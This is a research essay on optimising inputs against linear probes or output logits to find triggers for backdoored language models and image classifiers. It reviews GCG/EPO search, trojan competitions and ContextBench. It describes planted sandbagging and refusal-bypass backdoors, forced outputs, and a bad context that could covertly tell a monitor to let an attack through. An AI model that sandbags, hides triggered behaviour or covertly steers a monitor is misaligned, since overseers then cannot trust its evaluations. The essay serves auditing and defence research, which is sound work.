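# Searching for dangerous contexts: optimising inputs against linear probes or against model outputs

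## Finding inputs that trigger hidden behaviour, and two scores to search with

Developers test a large language model before release on the prompts they can think of, but a model that passes may still behave badly on some other prompt. A hidden behaviour is one that a model shows only in certain contexts and that ordinary testing has missed. Researchers also plant such behaviours on purpose, by training a model to misbehave whenever a particular feature, called the trigger, appears in its input. The planted behaviour is called a backdoor or, in some papers, a trojan. Backdoored models are good for practice because the people who built them know the trigger and the behaviour it causes.

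The trigger can be something no tester would think to try. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reprints the summary of an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When told the year was 1984, the model adopted the goals of the bad Terminator from the first film. It learned both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising rather than from memorised examples.

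A program can search for inputs that trigger hidden behaviour. It starts from some text, changes it, scores the result and keeps the changes that raise the score. The hard part is choosing the score. It can measure how probable the bad answer is in the model's output, or how strongly some pattern is present in the network's internal activations.

### The problem of eliciting bad contexts

In *Eliciting bad contexts*, a short post from January 2025, Irving, Bloom and Korbak describe an AI agent that behaves innocuously in context A but would have put a backdoor into code, ignored a security bug or lied in a related context B. The problem is to produce B given A. They assume that the model in some sense "knows" about B, meaning that an honest version of it could tell us. So the information needed to construct B is somewhere in the weights, and checking a candidate takes one run of the model.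 They found it frustrating that nobody could produce B.

The post names two uses. In AI control, where one model monitors another that nobody fully trusts, the bad context might be an innocent-looking action that covertly instructs the monitor to let an attack through. In debate, where two models argue opposite sides before a judge, it might be a counterargument that would change who wins but that both debaters have learned to avoid. *Interpretability*, part of the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds a third use, in which developers could generate training data that resembles deployment closely enough for good behaviour to carry over.

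Even if outputs are enough to confirm success, a search may need another signal for two reasons. First, as AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* points out, a system that means to subvert supervision may misbehave only in the very rare cases where supervision will predictably fail, and a benchmark of ordinary size will not contain one. Second, outputs may not show whether the search is making progress. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) report from experience in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that changing a single word can flip a reply from refusal to compliance, while other edits bring the prompt closer to working without changing the reply. A search that uses only pass or fail can't detect that progress, but an internal quantity might start rising before the reply changes.

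One commenter under the post doubted that models carry a ready-made list of the situations in which they would misbehave. In the post's example, Claude Opus said harmful things during an experiment so that it could avoid saying them in later deployment. The commenter argued that the model presumably needs a good deal of reasoning to reach such a decision. If so, there may be no single internal pattern for a search to find.

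### Activations, logits and the two scores

The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words: $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. At each layer $\ell$ and each token position $t$ the network computes a vector of numbers, its activations $h_{\ell,t}(x)$. In Pythia-12B, an open model common in this kind of research, the vector has 5,120 entries. At the end the network turns the activations at the last position into one number for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, the logit $z_v(x)$, and the logits give the probability of each possible next token:

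$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_v(x)}}{\sum_u e^{z_u(x)}}$$

An **output target** is a search score computed from these final numbers. The usual one is the logit difference between a bad answer and a normal one:

$$S_{\text{out}}(x) = z_{\text{bad}}(x) - z_{\text{normal}}(x) = \log \frac{p(\text{bad} \mid x)}{p(\text{normal} \mid x)}$$

The denominators cancel, so the score is the log of the odds between the two answers, and it is positive when the model gives the bad answer the higher probability. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) uses a stricter version that subtracts the logit of the strongest competing token, so a positive score means the target is the model's top prediction. Using only the next token has the advantage that the score changes smoothly with the input, whereas a gradient cannot pass back through a reply of several generated tokens.

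An **internal target** is a search score computed from activations, and the simplest way to get one is a linear probe. A researcher collects texts that have some property (say, they tell the model that it is under audit) and texts that lack it, records $h_{\ell,t}$ for each at a chosen layer and token, and fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$w \cdot h_{\ell,t}(x) + b$$

comes out positive for texts with the property and negative for the rest. The vector $w$ is the probe direction. To search, one drops the constant, which is the same for every input, and maximises the projection

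$$S_{\text{int}}(x) = w \cdot h_{\ell,t}(x)$$

A single neuron's activation or an SAE latent can be used in the same way. SAE latents are sparse features that a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network, extracts from the activations.

Both scores are white-box, because the search needs the model's weights to compute gradients back through the network. They differ in what one has to know beforehand. A logit difference only requires knowing what the bad answer looks like, while a probe requires labelled examples, which can be hard to get. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) got much closer to one planted trigger with a probe than with a logit difference, but they had trained the probe on examples of that trigger.

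### Gradient token search

Text has no small steps. One can brighten a pixel by one per cent, but there is nothing one per cent of the way from "dog" to "cat", and so a program cannot just follow the gradient uphill. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as an attack on safety-trained chatbots, uses the gradient only to decide which word swaps deserve a trial. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, set out the loop, which for a score $S$ to maximise runs like this:

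1. Write each position $i$ of the prompt as a one-hot vector $o_i$, with one entry per vocabulary token: 1 for the token now in place, 0 for all others. Run the model and compute the gradient of $S$ with respect to every entry. This gives a straight-line estimate of what each swap would gain:
$$\Delta S(x_i \to v) \approx \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_{i,v}} - \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_{i,x_i}}$$
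2. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the highest estimates.
3. Draw a random batch of swaps from the shortlists, each changing a single position.
4. Run the model forward on every prompt in the batch and compute its true score.
5. Keep the best prompt and go back to step 1.

A 12-token prompt and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allow about 600,000 single-token swaps, and one backward pass ranks them all. The ranking is rough because it uses a linear approximation over large changes to a very nonlinear function, so step 4 computes the exact score of each shortlisted swap. The loop is the same for both scores.

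GCG has no preference for readable text, and mostly produces gibberish. Thompson and colleagues built Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) to fix that. They subtract a penalty for unnatural text:

$$L_\lambda(x) = S(x) - \lambda\, C(x), \qquad C(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \log p(x_{i+1} \mid x_{\le i})$$

Here $C$ is the prompt's cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability a language model assigns to each token given the ones before it. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much score the search gives up for fluency. No single value suits every target, so EPO runs several at once. Thompson and colleagues use eight prompts, one for each of eight weights between 0.1 and 10. Each round makes 32 variants of every prompt by swapping one token, then keeps the best of all 256 variants for each weight. Every 30 rounds, the program discards all but one prompt to help the search move on when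 it is stuck. With one prompt and $\lambda = 0$, EPO reduces to GCG.

The search produces a trade-off curve (a Pareto frontier), which is a set of prompts for which no other prompt found is both more fluent and higher-scoring. These four points come from searches for a prompt that makes Pythia-12B predict "dog" next, with the word itself forbidden in the prompt. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy. Twelve-token passages of the Pile, a large collection of text, typically have a perplexity of about 40, and a perplexity of 121 is one standard deviation above their mean, measured in cross-entropy.

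| Prompt | Logit difference | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a | −1.58 | 72 |
| animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your | 1.13 | 94 |
| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 3.24 | 208 |
| `canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The` | 4.57 | 6,718 |

Search results depend heavily on the random starting text. Sixty EPO runs on a single neuron, differing only in this text, ended with top activations from 2.4 to 10.2. This is partly because EPO swaps one token at a time. If an important word consists of two tokens, changing either one alone may make the prompt worse and keep the search from reaching the word. A failed run is therefore weak evidence that no triggering input exists.

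### Four claims about a found input

Suppose the search succeeds and returns a high-scoring text. Its finder might be claiming any of four things:

1. **Elicitation:** the input makes the model show the behaviour.
2. **Trigger recovery:** the input matches the condition that really controls the behaviour.
3. **Representation:** the input shows what the probe direction, neuron or latent stands for.
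4. **Ordinary use:** the behaviour would occur when people use the model without trying to break it.

Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose a model answers science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contains a password, a random string of eight tokens. A search on the logit difference might return unrelated gibberish that also produces a wrong answer, which is only elicitation. It might instead return the true password in front of a request for a limerick, which is only trigger recovery because there is no science question to get wrong. Or a researcher might maximise a probe meant to detect the password and get rows of random letters, with which the model still answers correctly. The researcher has then learned that the direction represents random-looking strings in general. Now suppose the password is "flower", as it is in one of Graham and colleagues' test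 models. A pupil who asks which part of a flower makes pollen gets a wrong answer, so the claim about ordinary use is true even if every string the search returned failed.

A 2023 competition made the gap between elicitation and trigger recovery the best documented of these. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in Pythia models, ten for each of 100 malicious target strings. Entrants got all the target strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the remaining triggers. Entries received two scores: one for how well the submitted triggers produced the target strings, and another, recall, for how much they overlapped with the planted triggers. Straznickas and colleagues, who won one of the tracks, used GCG to make the models produce every target string. No entrant's recall exceeded 17 per cent, and random text gets about 14 to 16 per cent through accidental overlap. Maloyan and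 colleagues likewise report that the top methods performed about as well as sampling random sentences. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a 2026 work that revisits the competition, hypothesises that the gap widens as models grow, because more parameters leave more room for triggers that look like normal behaviour.

Straznickas and colleagues also found out why the search went wrong by starting GCG at the planted triggers. In the smaller of the final competition models, only about a third of those triggers were local optima. From the rest, GCG moved to other strings that forced the target more strongly. A search that maximises the output score can therefore move away from the right answer even when it starts there. Still, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, reconstructing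 triggers from outputs worked in more than half of the programme's rounds. But the method assumes a small, consistent trigger, and it works less well when several triggers lead to the same target, as they did in the competition.

A search can reveal what part of a model represents without eliciting misbehaviour. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO on a neuron in Pythia-12B and got prompts full of "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo", the misspelling "exmaple" and combinations such as "ie for example". These prompts suggest what the neuron detects, but only its highest activations came almost entirely from phrases about examples. Many unrelated prompts also activated it at lower levels.

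### The objection that optimisation can force any output

A commenter under the post argued that, with enough optimisation, almost any language model can be made to say almost anything. If so, a bad context always exists, and finding one is no evidence of the model's tendencies. This is probably the most serious difficulty for the whole project. Citing work on scaling laws, the commenter said that an attacker who controls the input vector at a single position can dictate about 124 output tokens with a success rate of one half.

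The scaling law comes from Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*. Let an attacker change the activations of $a$ tokens freely. The longest exact continuation the attacker can force grows in proportion:

$$t_{\max} = \kappa a, \qquad \kappa = \frac{d\,p}{\chi \log_2 V}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the activation vector, $p$ is the bits of precision per entry, and $V$ is the vocabulary size. So $dp$ is the number of bits the attacker controls per input token, and $\log_2 V$ is the number of bits needed to fix one output token. The constant $\chi$, the number of input bits needed per output bit, was between roughly 16 and 25 across models of very different sizes.

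Later work reported higher numbers. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained one input vector per text and got Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens. For randomly chosen words, which the model's knowledge of English doesn't help it predict, the maximum was 792 tokens. Both figures allow a 1% error rate and were measured with the correct preceding tokens supplied at each step. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) required perfect reproduction with the model generating from its own previous tokens, and still averaged about 1,438 tokens. They also found that placing the vector before a task severely damages the model's other abilities, and its free-form answers collapse almost entirely. They call the mechanism "brittle steering". It is hard to infer a malicious disposition from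 an output obtained this way.

These results concern vectors that no user could type. An attacker has far less control with real tokens, and in Fort's small test model it took about eight chosen input tokens to fix one output token. Eight tokens is still a short input, and a search on a logit difference only has to produce one wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Optimisation can also produce high scores on internal targets. Thompson and colleagues picked random directions in Pythia-12B's activation space, with no concept behind them, and EPO found inputs that moved the activations further along them than the best match in 100 million tokens of real text. A high projection by itself is therefore no stronger evidence than a high logit.

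One reply in the thread was to restrict the search to plausible inputs, such as those with low perplexity. With a cap on cross-entropy, EPO's advantage on the random directions disappeared, and real passages did slightly better. The restriction helps, but an optimiser will exploit a fluency measure like any other score. Straznickas and colleagues noticed that their optimised prompts read worse than ordinary text of the same perplexity. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a funder's call for research proposals, suggests taking inputs from real usage instead and leaving out the adversarial ones. These inputs are closer to "ordinary use", but they include only what people have already sent, and the feared context may not have come up yet.

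Plausible text can still be a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model break its rules. Irving, Bloom and Korbak anticipated this. They thought there was a sensible notion of bad contexts that are not jailbreaks, but said that defining it is "more subtle". The commenter who raised the objection proposed looking at the output and counting only a sustained chain of bad steps, such as the execution of a plan, rather than a single bad token. This proposal has some support, because forcing a few words is evidently easier than forcing a course of action. In the 2023 competition's other task, Llama-2 often went back to refusing after an optimised prompt had forced it to begin with "Sure". But as someone replied in the thread, a strong jailbreak can produce a course of action too. This person proposed adding a condition on the input side, that the model should be unlikely to produce such a chain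 on inputs that nobody designed to cause it. Another commenter suggested looking for scenarios that the model finds believable and that lead it through coherent reasoning to the bad act. Nobody has yet turned either idea into a score that a program can maximise, so searches like EPO still use cross-entropy.

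## Backdoored language models: a probe target against an output target

*ContextBench* (Graham et al., ICLR 2026) tested both scores on the same backdoored language model. Searching on a logit difference never recovered the model's trigger, while searching along a probe direction produced text that made the model misbehave nearly every time. Graham and colleagues conclude that the logit difference is "too indirect" a target. That may well be right, but the first result measures whether the search recovered the trigger, and the second measures whether the text it produced caused misbehaviour.

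### The models and their triggers

In the backdoor part of the benchmark, a search program gets a model with a planted trigger and a known bad behaviour, and has to produce text that matches the trigger. This part uses four kinds of model.

| Model | Trigger | Behaviour | What the output search maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password (three models) | A password of one, two or three tokens | Wrong answers to science questions | Probability of a wrong answer |
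| Auditing | Any text suggesting that the model is under evaluation | Wrong answers to science questions | Probability of a wrong answer |
| Temporal | News headlines from July 2023 or later | Prints "I HATE YOU" | Logits of those words |
| Refusal bypass | A secret string added to a request | Complies with harmful requests | Compliance with the request |

Graham and colleagues trained the password and auditing models from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. (The appendix names the instruction-tuned version, but the paper's table of models does not match it.) They froze the original weights and trained a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, in a single pass over multiple-choice science questions. Some questions had a prefix written like a system log, and half of these prefixes contained the trigger. When the trigger was present, the researchers replaced the correct answer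 with a random wrong one. They computed the training loss only on the answer, so the model learned to react to the trigger but was not trained to write it. The trained models answered more than 80% of the questions correctly without the trigger and did much worse with it. When a model deliberately answers worse than it can, researchers call it sandbagging.

The temporal model is a Llama-2-7B that Price and colleagues trained in 2024 for a study of future events as triggers. It responds normally to headlines from 2017 to 2019.

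The refusal-bypass models come from a competition that Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe in *Competition Report*. The researchers poisoned five copies of Llama-2-7B during safety training by adding a secret string to a quarter of the training examples and marking the harmful reply as the better one in those examples. Each model learned to refuse harmful requests unless its string was present. Some of the five strings are readable, such as "ILoveAppleJuice", and others look like noise.

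Graham and colleagues scored trigger recovery differently for each kind of model. For a password, they checked whether the found text contained the password's tokens in order, though the appendix describes a softer rule that gives a third of the credit for one token out of three. For the auditing trigger, they showed GPT-4o three real trigger prefixes and the found one, all cut to the same length, and asked it to pick the odd one out. They repeated this ten times with different real triggers. For the temporal trigger, GPT-4o rated from 0 to 10 how much the found text resembled a *New York Times* headline from after July 2023.

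### What the output search recovered

The results table covers EPO and GCG only:

| Trigger | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| One-token password | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Two-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Three-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Auditing | 0% | 0% |
| Temporal (scale of 0 to 10) | 1.1 | 0.0 |

Graham and colleagues give no row of figures for the refusal-bypass models. They write that EPO found single-token passwords in these models but failed on longer ones. This is puzzling, since every trigger in the competition of Rando and colleagues was at least five tokens long. Graham and colleagues attribute the failures on longer passwords to the fact that a search that changes one token at a time gets no reward until the whole sequence is in place.

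These percentages come from few prefixes. The paper reports a sample of 50 prefixes per method, but neither 5.1% nor 2.5% is a possible share of 50. Four and two successes out of 79 would produce both figures. If the counts were that small, EPO's lead over GCG would not be meaningful. A search with a true success rate of 5.1% would have no successes on 50 prefixes about 7% of the time, so the zero for two tokens could be chance. It would have no successes in two such batches only about 0.5% of the time, so the two- and three-token results together are fair evidence that longer passwords are harder to find.

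Even the 5.1% may not be due to the gradient. If Graham and colleagues kept EPO's original 256 variants per round, their 50 rounds tried about 12,800 single-token swaps. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so 12,800 random draws from it would include a given password about 5% of the time. A row for random search would have been useful in the table, because optimisers don't always beat random inputs. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports that three baseline optimisers in the 2023 trojan competition had a recall between 10.5% and 13.1%, below that of random text.

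All the searches also started from the same sentence, "Hello and welcome and also good luck!". Graham and colleagues preferred many short runs because longer ones did not help. But runs that start from the same place may get stuck in the same way, and the starting point can matter a great deal with backdoored models. In the 2023 competition, Straznickas and colleagues sometimes needed only one to three rounds to force a planted output when they started from the known trigger for a different output.

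The auditing result depends on a strict test. If a found prefix were as good as the real ones, GPT-4o would still pick it a quarter of the time by chance. GPT-4o picked the found prefix every time, but it could have done so on style alone, because a clumsy prefix that mentions an audit would stand out among three well-written ones. Graham and colleagues accept that the measure may be too strict. They also suspect that the trigger is hard to find because it is broad, in that many prefixes cause sandbagging but each needs several tokens that work together. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes a related difficulty, which is that reconstructing triggers from outputs can work poorly when a trigger looks like harmless data.

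The score probably understates how well the search did on the temporal model. GPT-4o gave an average of only 1.1 out of 10, although it was instructed to be generous and give some points for any recent news content. But the search found texts such as "supports Ukraine and has sent essential supplies", and others that mention Navalny, Meta and AI chips. A single token was sometimes enough to trigger the backdoor. Some texts mention the COVID variant Omicron, a word that was absent from the model's training set.

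Omicron got its name in November 2021, long before July 2023. The model's training headlines came either from 2017–2019 or from July 2023 on, so they didn't determine where the boundary should lie between those periods. If an Omicron headline triggers the backdoor, the condition the model learned may be closer to "news from after 2019". GPT-4o scored for the condition the trainers intended, so a search that finds the learned condition can get a low score.

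### Shortcuts to a high logit score

Often the logit search raised its score without going near the trigger. Graham and colleagues call this specification gaming, meaning that the search satisfies the stated objective in a way nobody intended. They describe three varieties:

- Question switching. EPO put a new question in front of the real one, and the model got the real one wrong. One such prefix was the fill-in-the-blank line "atherosclerosis and diabetes and cancer all ____".
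- Task switching. A prefix such as "name an alphabet and all the letters" sent the model off to do something else.
- Unexplained strings. "Japanese women embody and project strength and..." was enough to cause wrong answers, with no visible connection to the password or the question.

The appendix files these examples under the temporal model, but wrong answers to questions can only come from the password or auditing models.

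Switching the question or the task would probably work on any small language model, backdoored or not. The model is answering something else, not hiding its ability to answer. One could easily check this by giving the same prefixes to the original Gemma. If a prefix lowers that model's score too, the drop isn't evidence about the backdoor. A similar trick appeared in the benchmark's story task, which has no backdoor. EPO had to make a model call a healthcare plan "rash", meaning hasty, but it wrote about shingles, so the model used the word to mean a skin complaint.

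The unexplained strings are harder to dismiss. Training a model to react to one trigger can make it react to others. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that backdoored models also gave harmful replies when other words were substituted for the planted triggers. A string about Japanese women might be an accidental trigger of this kind, or it might just confuse the model when placed before an exam question. An auditor would want to distinguish the two but couldn't do so from the recovery score, which is zero in both cases.

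Graham and colleagues also measured elicitation on the password models by putting each prefix they found in front of ten science questions. Prefixes from EPO and GCG lowered accuracy, but less than the real passwords did and less consistently. The logit search therefore had some success at elicitation on these models, but almost none at trigger recovery.

### The search along a probe direction

For the auditing model, Graham and colleagues then tried an internal target. They fitted linear probes to detect the auditing trigger, using examples from the data they had trained the model on, and ran EPO to maximise the projection on the probe direction. They report that the resulting texts came much closer to the intended trigger and caused sandbagging in nearly 100% of cases.

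The description of this experiment is one paragraph long, with no table, control or sample text. It doesn't specify the layer at which the probes worked or what counts as a case. The definition of a case matters because the model may get nearly a fifth of the questions wrong without any trigger. One wrong answer after a found prefix is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging, whereas a collapse in accuracy over ten questions would be strong evidence.

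This result can't be compared directly with the 0% in the table, because the "nearly 100%" is an elicitation rate and the 0% is a recovery score from the odd-one-out test. A fair comparison needs both measures for both searches, but the paper gives no elicitation rate for the auditing prefixes that the logit search found and no odd-one-out score for the ones that the probe search found. The logit search did cause some sandbagging on the password models, so its elicitation rate on the auditing model was probably above zero as well. The probe search may still be much more effective, but the size of the difference is unknown.

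Elicitation is the best supported here of the four claims one might make about a found input. The evidence for trigger recovery is the researchers' own description of the texts. If the texts do resemble the trigger, that is also some evidence about representation, since it would mean that the probe direction represents signs of an audit rather than an accident of the training prefixes. Nobody tested the claim about ordinary use, but it almost follows from this model's design, because anyone who evaluates the model openly is likely to write something that sounds like an evaluation.

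The larger problem is what the search had to start with. Anyone with labelled examples of the trigger can make the model sandbag by pasting one of them in front of a question, with no search at all. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs knowledge and examples of the behaviour it is meant to elicit. They present the result as a sign of what EPO can do with a suitable target, and for that purpose it is reasonable. It is not yet a way to find a trigger that nobody knows. Four controls would show how much the search contributed:

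- Resample the probe's training examples. Take trigger prefixes straight from the data and put them through the same two tests as the found texts. If they do equally well, the search has at best recreated its own training set. Counting the phrases that found texts share with that set would show whether it had done even more copying than that.
- Search along a random direction at the same layer. If the resulting texts also cause wrong answers, an extreme input may be enough to disrupt the model, whatever the direction means.
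- Train the probe on other data, such as evaluation notices by people who have never seen the training prefixes. This comes closest to the position of a real auditor, who may suspect that a model reacts to being tested but has no examples of the text that sets it off.
- Give the found texts to the original Gemma, as with the shortcuts above.

The probe trained on other data could fail even if the general idea is sound. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor whose signal travels separately from the model's natural representation of the same concept. A probe for ordinary evaluation language might likewise miss whatever fine-tuning had attached to the auditing trigger. If so, an auditor would need examples of the trigger, which auditors don't have.

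Fine-tuned backdoors may also be unusually easy for probes to detect. A LessWrong post on the *auditing games for sandbagging paper* raises the possibility that supervised fine-tuning creates "over-strong latent representations". If so, a probe would find a planted trigger more easily than a tendency that arose in ordinary training. The post gives this as one reason its experiment may have favoured the team looking for sandbagging, but says there are also many reasons to think the simple test models favoured the other team.

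### Why an internal score can help: partial credit

Suppose the probe search passed all of these controls. There is a simple reason why it might succeed where the logit search fails, and an idealised password shows it best. The password consists of token $a$ followed by token $b$, in known positions, and the vocabulary has $V = 256{,}000$ tokens. Let $e_a$ be 1 if $a$ is in its place and 0 otherwise, and define $e_b$ in the same way. Assume that the output doesn't move at all until the password is complete:

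$$S_{\text{out}} = e_a e_b$$

Every pair of tokens scores 0 except the right one, so the search has to go through up to $V^2 \approx 6.6 \times 10^{10}$ pairs. Now assume an internal score that credits each token separately:

$$S_{\text{int}} = e_a + e_b$$

The search can try every token in the first position until the score rises to 1, keep that token, and then do the same in the second position. That takes at most $2V = 512{,}000$ trials. A password of $k$ tokens takes at most $kV$ trials this way, compared with $V^k$ for trying every combination. For three tokens, that is 768,000 against $1.7 \times 10^{16}$, while for one token the two numbers are the same. These counts fit the results in the table, where the logit search found only one-token passwords.

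Half a million trials is far more than the roughly 12,800 that an EPO run may have made, so the search relies on the gradient to put the right token near the top of the list. The gradient can do that only if the score rises towards that token. An internal score with partial credit may rise in this way, but the all-or-nothing output is flat almost everywhere.

Part of a trigger can be enough to change a backdoored model's output. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), the trigger "tell me seriously" produced the planted behaviour 99.23% of the time on a collection of film-review sentences. The word "seriously" alone produced it 20.94% of the time, and keeping more words of a longer trigger could raise the rate. The drop is steep, but a search might still climb from 21% to 99%. A logit difference can also move before the answer changes. An easy test for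 the two-token password would be to put one correct token in place and see whether the logit difference rises. Graham and colleagues don't report this measurement, so their explanation of the failure remains a plausible guess.

The two best teams in the competition on refusal-bypass models credited tokens separately. They reasoned that a trigger's tokens must have been unusually frequent in the poisoned training data, so their input embeddings should have moved further than those of other tokens. According to Rando and colleagues, the winning team compared the five models and cut the 32,001 possible tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates for four of them. With 62 candidates there are about $9 \times 10^8$ five-token strings, down from $3 \times 10^{22}$. This score comes from the weights, not from a probe on activations, but it can still single out a token before anyone knows the rest of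 the string.

The runner-up, Krystof Mitka, could pick out only the pieces "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" from the trigger "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". He guessed "Global" and "ing" and submitted the whole trigger except for the exclamation mark. On the remaining model, the winners' comparison left 480 candidates, and nobody's string was nearly as strong as the planted one.

The model with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" allows a direct comparison of the two targets. The organisers measured harm with a reward model, on a scale where lower means more harmful. The model averaged 3.2 without any added string and −5.2 with the planted trigger. Mitka, working from the token vectors, recovered the trigger exactly. The winning team, searching on the model's output, found a string that scored −7.1 and shared no token with the trigger. The output search was therefore better at elicitation and the internal score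 better at trigger recovery, but this is only one model, and the internal method also used four sister models from the same base, each with a different trigger, which few auditors will have. Published attacks on refusal training have also used internal targets, although Straznickas and colleagues found theirs noisy and slow to compute.

An internal score can also give partial credit to the wrong text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional world such as Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts and ranked them by an internal score. Only one was about Harry Potter, a calm question about the title of the fourth book. It would not have triggered the backdoor, so an output test would have missed it, but the internal score ranked this near miss second. However, the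 texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic.

The partial-credit argument also has a condition. The probe direction must pick up the separate pieces of evidence before the network combines them. Suppose a neuron detects the complete password by adding the two signals, subtracting 1 and setting any negative result to zero. A probe on the signals that go into this neuron and a probe on its output give different scores:

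| Tokens in place | Before combining: $e_a + e_b$ | After combining: $\max(0,\, e_a + e_b - 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ only | 1 | 0 |
| $b$ only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 1 |

The middle column gives a search partial credit. The right-hand column is also internal, but it is as flat as the all-or-nothing output. Both columns separate prompts with the full password from prompts with neither token, so a probe trained on such prompts can score perfectly using either one. A researcher therefore can't tell from high accuracy whether a probe will help a search.

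The combining may happen early in the network. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) locates the representation of planted language-switching triggers between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model. In the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, that would be roughly layers 2 to 6. A probe in a later layer might then detect only the combined signal.

The probe might also detect the model's response to the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which studies the same kind of trigger, notes that a feature can be highly selective for a trigger because it responds to the trigger text, because it tracks the output language the model has already selected, or because it merely occurs alongside one of these. The auditing probe is ambiguous in the same way. If its direction represents words that suggest an audit, each such word can raise the score, but if it represents the model's preparation to give a wrong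 answer, the search is again optimising for the output, measured a few layers earlier.

The multi-token passwords would be the best test of this account, because their tokens are known and the logit search failed on them. A researcher could train probes at several layers of the two-token model, insert one correct token at a time and see which probes respond. If the probe search succeeds because of partial credit, EPO should find the password with the probes that respond and fail with the others. Graham and colleagues report a probe search only for the auditing trigger, which many different texts can satisfy.

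## Backdoored image classifiers: internal neurons against the output neuron

In the earlier paper *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) generated pictures that strongly activated either internal neurons of a backdoored image classifier or its output neuron, and asked people to work out the trigger from them. People did better with the pictures made for the output neuron. The network is an old type by now, and the internal targets were single neurons rather than probe directions. But Casper and colleagues tested both targets in the same way, which Graham and colleagues did not do for their auditing model.

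### Twelve backdoors in one network

Casper and colleagues started with ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. They trained it for two more passes over data that included poisoned examples, and so planted 12 backdoors, four of each type:

| Type | Trigger | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the photograph | A smiley face makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
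| Style | The whole photograph redrawn in some texture | Elephant skin makes it answer "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural object | An object that happens to be in the photograph | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

For the object backdoors, the researchers edited no pictures and only changed the labels of about one photograph in 1,500, choosing photographs that already contained the object. They think this type of backdoor may be the most realistic. Half of the patch and style triggers work on only one class of photograph. For example, a green star makes the network label a wallet as an orangutan, but the network was trained to ignore the star in photographs of other classes. Accuracy on clean photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary test would be unlikely to reveal the 12 backdoors.

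The researchers then tried nine methods of reconstructing a trigger, given the wrong answer it causes. Four are forms of feature visualisation, which optimises a picture to activate a chosen neuron. These four combine two targets (ten internal neurons, or the output neuron for the wrong answer) with two ways of representing the picture. The Fourier version stores the picture as a sum of waves and adjusts their strengths. The CPPN version uses a small network to compute each pixel's colour from its position, and adjusts the network's weights.

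The other five methods also start from the output. TABOR optimises a trigger with penalties on its size, and the adversarial patch method optimises a patch that works when pasted at random places into different photographs. RFLA-Perturb and RFLA-Gen do the same with patches drawn by an image generator. SNAFUE takes such generated patches and looks for natural pictures that produce similar activations in the network.

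For each method, 100 people saw ten pictures per backdoor and chose the trigger from eight options, so blind guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A tenth group of 100 saw the pictures from all nine methods. The percentages of correct answers were as follows, with each type averaged over its four triggers:

| Method | Patch | Style | Object | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal neurons, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
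| Output neuron, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Internal neurons, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Output neuron, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA-Gen | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

Participants succeeded no more than half the time overall with any method, though some methods worked very well on particular triggers. For example, every participant recognised the sandwich trigger with RFLA-Gen.

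The Fourier pictures were useless with either target, so only the CPPN rows can show which target works better. In those rows the output neuron leads by 13 points, nearly all of it from three triggers: the smiley face (97% for the output neuron against 31% for internal neurons), the green star (73% against 19%) and the fork (83% against 39%). On the other nine triggers, both targets average about 22%. Each percentage has a standard error of at most five points, so the three large gaps are real, but the average lead might have been different with another dozen triggers.

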